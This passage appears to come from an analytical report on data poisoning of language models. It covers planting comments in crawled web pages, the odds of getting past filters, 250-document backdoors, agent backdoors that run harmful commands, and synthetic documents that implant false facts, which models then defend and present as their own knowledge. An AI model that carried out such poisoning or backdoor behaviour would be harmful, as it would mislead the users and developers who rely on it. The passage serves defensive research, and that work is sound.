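Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on saved copies, replacing existing comments with planted ones of about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3.

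| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language test | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5 per cent. Multiplying this by the other two factors, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, gives about 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent. Experiments have found that 250 planted documents are enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

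Most of those attempts would fail at once because 96.6 per cent of pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. However, in a separate count by the same researchers, at most 23 per cent of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who could post only on those pages would have to try about 820,000 pages in total.

The formula also leaves out timing. The sample consists of pages the crawler had already fetched, so it cannot show whether the crawler would visit after a new comment appeared and before a moderator deleted it. Spam filters on live sites would also stop some comments, so 0.13 per cent is probably too high for a comment on a random page. For a page known to be in English, the figure is too low, because the language test would remove very little and the odds would be about two and a half times better.

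The researchers point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes. But to reach that share, somebody would have to comment on every page that allows comments, tens of millions of them in a single crawl.

The wording of the comment made little difference. Ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time and planted ones 5.5 per cent, and several rounds of rewriting by GPT-4.1 did not significantly improve a planted comment's chances. The filters score whole pages, so a false sentence under a well-written travel article benefits from the article's quality.

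### Adverts and rewritten pages

Adverts also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not get that text into a corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found that about 93 per cent were empty and none contained a text advert. This is because advertising networks fill the slots by script after the page loads, as the Glassbridge sites do with their articles.

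Running the scripts on 10,000 pages did not help, because most adverts then appeared in sealed frames that text extraction cannot read. The researchers left out sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page themselves and a crawler would collect like any other article.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite several kinds of planted text in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, a nonsense word meant to trigger hidden behaviour in 6.7 per cent, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3 per cent.

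Rewriting therefore works well against crude poisoning but poorly against plausible false claims. It could also make a forgery harder to recognise. The Indian Army pointed to language errors in the forged order about Lieutenant General Singh, and a rewriting model would probably correct those errors while keeping the claim that he had lost his command.

### What the planted text did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text changes a model by training five small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web pages mixed with short exchanges that favoured one name over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped names, and recorded how often the model assigned the higher probability to the sentence that agreed with the planted text. Models trained without the planted text did so 52 to 55 per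 cent of the time.

The models were then fine-tuned to act as assistants, a step called instruction tuning, on data with no planted text. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size when planted text made up 0.001 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens.

| Weights | 0.001%: before tuning | 0.001%: after tuning | 0.1%: before tuning | 0.1%: after tuning | Effect remaining at 0.1% |
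| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The effect is large at every model size before tuning, but little of it remains in the two largest models afterwards. Each score comes from 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of names, so a remaining shift of one to three points could be chance. When the planted text was plain prose without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", a format closer to that of military documents, the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 18.2 points before tuning to slightly below zero afterwards.

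These doses are also much larger than 250 documents. The biggest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001 per cent of that is about 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 planted comments. At the measured odds, getting that many into a corpus would take seven to eight million attempts. The filtering and training results therefore describe different attacks and cannot simply be combined. Whether planted text can make models believe a false fact about a navy, rather than prefer one brand over another, is a separate experimental question.

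### Other filters give other odds

HalfLife's figure applies to Olmo 3's filters, and other filters can be much stricter or looser. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the filters behind the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM corpora removed about 90 per cent of the data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran one set of material through rebuilt versions of three public pipelines. Some of it came from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately wrong text and code to crawlers. Human reviewers found errors in about 70 per cent of the text documents they checked.

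| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine software documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text from Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |

FineWeb's filters kept the false text far more often than the genuine software documentation. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, removed much of both. Software documentation is only a stand-in for weapons manuals, but those manuals are also full of numbers, part codes and tables, so the same rule would probably remove many of the manuals too.

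Only one small check has compared these simulations with a real corpus. It used Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated nonsense. Zhang and colleagues found that two crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. Their version of FineWeb's pipeline passed about 3 per cent of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived. They searched the 443 million documents that FineWeb had kept from those crawls and found one Nepenthes page. This suggests that the simulated rates are about right, though a single page is weak evidence. No one has run a comparable search to test HalfLife's 0.13 per cent.

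### Manuals, scans and documents with few hosts

HalfLife's result applies best to short typed remarks about military documents, because these are very like comments. For example, a War Thunder player might quote a figure from a leaked page in a forum reply, or a reader might repeat the figure of 71,500 Ukrainian dead under a news story. The result applies less well to the documents themselves, which reach training data by other routes.

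PDFs make up only about 0.6 per cent of Common Crawl, according to *FinePDFs* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building a corpus from them. Until March 2025 the crawler kept only the first megabyte of any file. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. The limit truncated 23 per cent of the files, but those files held 63 per cent of the text. Two common programs recovered only 1.4 and 11.4 per cent of the text from the truncated files.

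The limit is now five megabytes. That would still have truncated 6 per cent of those files, which together held 30 per cent of the text. A long manual full of diagrams is therefore much more likely to drop out of the data than a forged one-page letter.

A developer can request the whole file again from the original website. Hugging Face tried this for 303 million PDFs and obtained 137 million that passed a file-type check. This method will not recover a leaked document that the site has deleted. The site may also return a different file from the one the crawler fetched, the same weakness that Carlini's team found in image collections. Comparing the start of the new file with the stored fragment would catch many substitutions.

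A complete PDF may be filtered less strictly than a web page. Hugging Face skipped most of the usual filtering rules for PDFs because it considered them cleaner and scarcer than web pages. Apart from language checks and deduplication, it removed only the 13.8 per cent of English files it classed as spam. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the Italian documents in the resulting corpus.

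Ettinger and colleagues were stricter when they developed Olmo 3, discarding PDFs that were more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers. A sheet of casualty estimates or weapon specifications, genuine or forged, could easily exceed either limit.

Scanned pages need text-recognition software, which can introduce false text. On about 0.1 per cent of pages, mostly blank ones or pictures, Hugging Face's software produced fluent paragraphs unrelated to the page. The team found these by a telltale opening and used a second model to confirm and remove them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that drops blank or faded pages and documents whose transcription is broadly unreliable. That would exclude many bad photocopies. Photographs posted as ordinary image files, like Teixeira's, would not enter a PDF collection.

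Whether a text survives filtering is harder to predict when its copies are on only a few websites. Suppose ten unrelated websites carry the text of a leaked document, a crawler has stored all ten pages, and each has a 5.5 per cent chance of passing the filters. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or 43 per cent. If all ten copies are on one forum, their chances of passing are not independent. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that screens pages by web address before it examines their text, and a rejection at any stage is final. Blocking the forum would therefore remove all ten copies at once.

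Blocking web addresses suits a source like the Pravda network, whose domains researchers can list. It is poorly suited to false comments scattered across thousands of respectable sites, because a developer would have to discard the sites too. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, so that a developer can remove them or filter them more strictly. Removing comments would also remove forum replies that correct false figures.

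## Experiments with 250 poisoned documents

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment with a nonsense keyword, not with false information. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to write gibberish whenever the keyword appeared. Researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The result drew attention because the number of documents needed hardly changed as the models and their training corpora grew.

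### Seventy-two models and one keyword

The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, had either half or twice that amount. The corpora therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each corpus and ran every combination three times.

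A poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, continued with the keyword and ended in several hundred random tokens. To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

N is the number of tokens, and p(token) is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 per cent, the perplexity is 100.

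Each model then continued 300 test passages, with and without the keyword. The team counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success, because the text was visibly degraded at that point. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that the 7- and 13-billion-weight models began to write gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The runs with only 100 therefore ended just before the backdoor appeared. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. The number needed was thus nearly constant, but if anything it fell as the models grew.

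### A fixed count and a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of a corpus is that total divided by the corpus's size in tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on matching the share that 250 documents have in the smallest corpus. Olmo 3 was not part of the experiment.

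| Corpus | Tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.007% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest in the experiment | 6 billion | 0.007% | 250 |
| Largest in the experiment | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 10,800 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% | About 247,000 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of 43 from the smallest corpus to the largest, yet the backdoor still worked. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the corpus, in which case a developer could dilute the poison by collecting more text. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, more clean text offers little protection, and a bigger crawl gives the attacker more places to plant the same few documents. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page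 could add more poisoned text by making that page longer.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, and also in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these runs implies that a hundred times as much data would require only about five more poisoned examples. A defence developer who fine-tunes a model on field manuals could therefore not rely on adding more manuals to prevent a backdoor.

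General damage to a model does depend on the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the corpus, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with model size and training length. For this kind of harm, adding clean text does dilute the poison.

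### Why a keyword is easier to teach than a false claim

A made-up keyword hardly ever appears in ordinary text. In the experiment's training data, gibberish followed nearly every occurrence of the keyword, and adding another billion tokens of ordinary text would not have changed that. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

True claims about a known weapon dilute a false one. Suppose 250 planted pages list 40 seaworthy patrol boats in the invented navy, and 1,000 genuine pages list 25. The planted pages make up 20 per cent of the pages on the subject (250 / 1,250). If the developer collects ten times as much text and finds 10,000 genuine pages, the planted share falls to 2.4 per cent (250 / 10,250). By contrast, planted pages make up about 100 per cent of the pages containing the keyword, however large the corpus becomes.

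An obscure subject is more like the experiment's keyword, because few genuine pages mention it. If only three genuine pages mentioned a minor coastal radar, 250 planted pages would make up 99 per cent of the pages about it. Subjects with so little genuine coverage are called data voids, and the 250-document experiment did not test one.

DFRLab cited the 250-document result when it predicted that Pravda pages would skew later models. The result offers little support for that prediction on well-covered subjects. A Pravda article about NATO forces in Ukraine has no secret trigger, and it competes with years of other reporting. Testing whether planted documents can teach a model a false fact requires a different kind of experiment.

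### Whether the poison survives later training

Developers train a model further before anyone uses it, which may remove a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "persistence" for how well a poison's effect withstands further training, defences or a change of task.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test this with poisoned pretraining, and published their results in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a year before the 250-document study. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots, using good answers and pairs of better and worse answers.

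| What the poison taught | Trigger needed? | Effect after later training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, even with 0.001% poison |
| Repeat the private text of a prompt | Yes | Survived |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Favour one product, or one wrong fact, in a comparison | No | Survived |

The comparisons come closest to planting a false belief. One of the false claims was that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, which contradicts a great deal of other text. But the 100 comparisons shared 100 million tokens of poison, or about a million each, which is more than twice the size of the entire 250-document backdoor. The researchers did not try a smaller dose for this attack. They also measured only which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, so a shift toward the false answer does not necessarily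 mean that a chatbot would have stated it on its own.

The smallest dose at which the gibberish backdoor clearly survived was 0.001 per cent of the training data, or a million tokens. Each poisoned document was a short chat, so this was probably several thousand documents. The study therefore does not show that a backdoor made with 250 documents would survive.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would last through realistic later training. Their tests of the German backdoor suggest that it might not. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning on German questions with English answers almost eliminated it in one model. However, that fine-tuning trained directly against the planted behaviour, which a developer who did not know about the backdoor might not do.

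Experiments that plant the backdoor during fine-tuning have given mixed results too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals made the backdoor work more than 90 per cent of the time, but later training on clean pairs of answers deactivated it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a more durable backdoor. Clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 100 to 40 per cent in a model with 7 billion weights, and to 49 per cent in one with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, the rates were 44 and 55 per cent. Each rate was measured on 100 prompts, so the small rises may be due to chance. A version designed to last still worked on 81 per cent of prompts in the larger model and 74 per cent in the smaller one.

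Later training can erase a backdoor, weaken it or leave it largely intact, depending on the planted behaviour and what the model is later trained to do. A developer therefore cannot assume that ordinary chatbot training has removed a backdoor.

### Poisoned pretraining and an agent's actions

An agent is a model that acts as well as writes, for example by running commands on a computer. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a harmful command (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

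The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's own request. Poisoned documents that stated in ordinary technical prose that the trigger calls for the command worked much better than ones that showed example conversations. The table gives results for the prose documents after all the later training, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

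| Weights | Ordinary trigger: one try | Ordinary trigger: any of 32 tries | Rare trigger: one try | Rare trigger: any of 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The paper's headline rate of about 92 per cent counts a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in any of 32 tries. On a single try the rate was about half. The rare trigger worked on 1.8 per cent of single tries. If every prompt had that same chance, independently, on each try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on about 44 per cent of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5 per cent, so the backdoor must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

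These results needed far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents, and the agents never produced the command in five runs with 250 documents. At the odds Graf and colleagues measured, getting 500,000 documents into a corpus would take 2,000 times as many attempts as getting 250 in.

The number of documents did not consistently predict the success rate at smaller doses either. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 20.8 per cent for the 1.7-billion-weight model but only 0.8 per cent for the 4-billion-weight model, which was trained on a larger corpus. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight model reached 1.4 per cent. The team ran each of these combinations only once, and repeated runs at the full dose had varied widely, so chance may explain much of the difference.

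Even so, this experiment is closer to planted military documents than the gibberish experiment is. The poisoned documents were readable and stated something false, and the agents later acted on it. But the false statement was an invented rule about an invented file location, so no genuine text contradicted it.

### Models of frontier size

No model poisoned during pretraining in these studies had more than 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the leading models are far larger, and that making a model output gibberish is much simpler than giving it a complex hidden behaviour. Olmo 3's corpus is about 23 times as large as the largest in the 250-document experiment. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant over a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, so a sudden change just beyond that range is unlikely,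 but this is extrapolation.

Larger models may even be easier to attack. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with every increase in model size, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. However, their largest model had only 4 billion weights, and they do not know how a backdoor would be affected by the extra stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after the main pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found a clear link with model size for only one of their four attacks, the one that made models repeat private text.

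The fine-tuning evidence includes a large commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which learned its backdoors through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. But that model is several generations old, and 50 to 100 examples of the opposite behaviour were enough to greatly weaken its German backdoor.

### A dormant trigger in a defence system

A defence ministry usually tests a model before adopting it, but a model with a backdoor can pass any test that does not include the trigger. Before later training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean ones. The finished agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries when the prompt had no trigger.

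A trigger made of ordinary words is a particular problem for secret systems because it might be part of a ship's name or a folder on the ministry's own network, which outside testers would never type. In the agent experiment, file locations that had not appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that had, so blocking a list of known triggers would not be enough. Testers would need realistic names and files from the system where the model will run.

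The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years looking for ways to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches: searching a model's weights for statistical oddities, and working backwards to reconstruct the trigger. Both are harder to use on large language models, and the agency's researchers consider completely removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem.

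Detectors can also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. In one test on language models, the four best detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly when every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied greatly, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, detectors did only slightly worse when backdoors were less reliable. An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the model every day.

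The harm a trigger could do depends on what it sets off. If a web page containing the gibberish keyword reached an analyst's search tool, the analyst would lose the tool, perhaps during a crisis, but would see at once that something was wrong. A harmful command could cause damage before anyone noticed. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting what it can reach and asking a person to approve risky steps. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, but they would not catch a changed troop estimate in an otherwise normal report, because the agent would have run no suspicious command. None of these experiments tested a trigger that makes such a change.

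## Experiments that teach models false facts

A planted document can do harm without any hidden trigger. If a model trains on pages that list 40 seaworthy patrol boats for the invented navy, and later repeats that figure when asked, the forger has succeeded. Several teams have tested for this effect with a method they call synthetic document fine-tuning. They invent a fact, use one language model to generate thousands of documents written as if it were true, train another model on those documents and then question it.

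Most of these researchers want to make AI safer. For example, a model that mistakes a test for ordinary use may show misbehaviour it would otherwise hide. Anthropic also uses the method to train Claude, with documents that fit the written principles it wants Claude to follow.

### Forty thousand documents about one claim

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true. The model wrote many kinds of documents that might mention the claim, then revised them to remove contradictions. One set recommended baking cakes at 450°F with frozen butter, instead of the usual 350°F and room-temperature butter. In their main experiments, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on 40,000 such documents.

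They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, and "belief" means only that here. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats some of their experiments, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check.

Some tests used multiple-choice or open questions about the false claim. In the hardest test, the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions and had to choose the more likely one. Gravity weakens with the square of distance (F ∝ 1/r²), but one set of documents gave the cube instead (F ∝ 1/r³). After training on them, Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but chose the true law when it had both descriptions to compare.

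A model might learn unusually well or badly from machine-written documents. To check, the team collected real news reports about events that happened after the model's training ended. Given the same number of tokens, the model learned about equally well from real and machine-written documents. The results may therefore carry over to ordinary web pages, although the real reports in this comparison were true.

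### Four degrees of plausibility

In a larger set of tests, reported in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They sorted the facts into four groups by plausibility.

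| Kind of claim | Example | What the model already knew | Could a probe tell it from a true fact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing about the event | No |
| Event before it ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened | In two of five cases |
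| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough to contradict the claim on inspection | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science | Yes |

The last column comes from a separate experiment on a smaller model. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the same model, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, to find the false ones. Even these probes could not separate the most plausible false claims from genuine knowledge. They could separate the others, but that does not prove the model disbelieved those claims, because a probe may pick up quirks of the synthetic documents.

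Plausibility also predicted how well training worked. Before implanting a fact, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of their tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a much weaker predictor.

The results for recent events look stronger than they are. The scores leave out ambiguous answers and refusals:

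belief rate = answers fitting the false claim / answers clearly fitting either version

A model that refuses half the questions and gives the false answer to the rest would score 100 per cent. The fine-tuned models refused about 20 per cent of open questions about events after the end of training, while the original models refused about 50 per cent. The true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the original model often favoured the false version even before fine-tuning.

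### Using a false fact and defending it

To rule out the possibility that a model was simply repeating a sentence from its training documents, Slocum and colleagues set tasks in which the false fact mattered but the question did not mention it. They asked the model trained on the cake documents to write software for a smart oven, describe heat safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The false temperature affected the answers, including the budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Most of the implanted facts affected answers to related questions in this way, although egregiously false ones did so less in practical tasks.

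A false military fact could spread in the same way. If a model had learned that a radar's range was longer than it is, it might underestimate how many radars a country needed to watch its coast. An analyst could then receive a wrong total in a report that never mentioned the range.

The researchers next tried to talk the models out of the false facts. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and it usually missed them unless the claim was egregious. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns, but the trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented documents.

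Longer reasoning also made little difference. The team implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed which version of a fact it supported partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. But 1,200 tokens is short by current standards, and today's leading models can often search the web while they reason. The researchers also accept that developers may train future models to question what they have learned.

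Giving a model a correct document does not necessarily undo its training on false facts. When Wang and colleagues put a description of the true facts in the model's prompt, it switched to the true option in multiple-choice questions, but its answers to open questions changed much less. A system that retrieves an accurate page about a radar might therefore still use a false figure it learned in training.

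### Reading a claim and training on it

A model that has only read a false claim in its prompt gives it up more easily than a model trained on the claim. Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the best one. The prompted models used the claims in related tasks about as readily as the trained models did, but often abandoned them when challenged.

Models given a false fact in the prompt also tend to reveal where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact placed there. Models trained on a false fact instead present it as their own knowledge and may invent supporting details. An analyst who asks such a model for its source could therefore get a reference that does not exist, even though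 the model learned the claim from real documents with false contents.

Training can make a model less likely to say that its information came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact placed in a marked field of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that field and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When challenged, the model still abandoned the false facts more often than models trained on one particular fact. A defence developer who trained a model to treat supplied documents as authoritative might accidentally make it less likely to mention them as its source, though the experiment did not test this.

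Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact also lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an "Ondari River" that the researchers had made up. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

### The number of documents

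Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false facts typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. Adding more documents continued to strengthen egregious claims after the plausible ones had levelled off.

For the same total amount of training, the researchers could replace 40,000 different documents with a much smaller set, repeated many times, without weakening models' belief in plausible claims. Belief in egregious claims fell, however. For one claim, about a comment that supposedly makes human reviewers ignore computer code, it dropped from 80 to 50 per cent when the team repeated 2,000 documents.

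Models trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about a false claim roughly as well as models trained on many kinds of document, but they were much worse at applying the claim to related subjects. A forged memo that spreads only as copies might therefore teach a model to repeat a figure. If a newsletter, forum thread and encyclopaedia entry also discuss the memo, the figure could affect the model's other answers.

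These experiments concentrate false text far more than a web crawl would. Half of the new training material was about one claim, and the model was trained on it after its ordinary training had finished. The experiments resemble a ministry fine-tuning a model on a contaminated collection of reports more than a developer building a corpus of trillions of tokens. Common Crawl contains about as many English pages from the Pravda network as there were documents in these experiments, but those pages cover a great many claims.

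### Medical falsehoods that standard tests missed

A 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues at New York University came closer to web conditions. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they used 2,000 false articles to place medical misinformation in one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent. The resulting model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm.

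The articles averaged 500 tokens, about the same as Slocum and colleagues' documents, and 2,000 articles is at the low end of the range in which implanting facts began to work. But the two experiments measured different things. The 4.8 per cent rise in harmful content shows that the poisoned model gave somewhat worse answers overall, not that it consistently treated any particular claim as true.

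Most outsiders would also find it difficult to get 2,000 texts into a corpus. Graf and colleagues measured a success rate of about 0.13% for comments on random web pages. At that rate, it would take about 1.5 million attempts (2,000 / 0.0013), and each comment would be only about a tenth as long as one of these articles. Someone who owns a network of websites would find it much easier.

The poisoned medical model did as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) also reports that versions of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, scored about as well on standard benchmarks when fine-tuned on poisoned medical data as when fine-tuned on clean data.

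A model can learn a few false facts with little effect on its overall test score. If two questions on a 1,000-question test concern a falsified subject, a model that gets both wrong because of the false documents scores only 0.2 percentage points lower, a difference easily hidden by the normal variation between models. A defence ministry could test a model thoroughly on the world's navies and still miss a false figure about one class of patrol boat, unless the test included that figure.

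### Learning which sources to trust

Training could in principle teach a model to discount unreliable sources. If statements from a ministry's website usually help a model predict later text and statements from a blog do not, the model might take in new statements from the ministry more readily, even though nobody has labelled either source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that this can happen. They call it implicit meta-learning because the model learns how much to learn from each kind of text.

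Slocum and colleagues found that the supposed source of a document's claims had little effect on how well it implanted false facts. They attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and all three versions worked equally well. The documents' consistency with the invented story mattered much more. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the implanted facts on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

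These findings may be compatible. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents all supported the same claim, so the model did not have to choose between sources during training. Reputation may matter more when sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues found that models reading two conflicting tables favoured the one from a government agency, at least until the researchers repeated the other table.

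If the result holds for military forgeries, some errors that reveal a forgery to people may not stop a model from learning its false claims. For example, the forged DRDO letter carried the name of an invented scientist, but in the experiments, documents that cited invented people taught models false facts as effectively as documents that cited real ones. Inconsistency might do more to prevent this learning, for instance when people change a forgery's figures as they repeat it.

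### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the specific false claims. The warnings weakened the models' belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones.

The model could understand the warnings, and when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. But it apparently did not use this ability while training on them. The training objective helps explain this, because pretraining-style training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and a model that has learned the false story predicts the rest of the document better.

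The researchers also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to treat a set of false facts as true. This did keep the model from accepting the facts once the instruction was removed. The same instruction was less effective at this in ordinary documents. The researchers suspect that the conversations taught the model to play a role without changing its normal answers.

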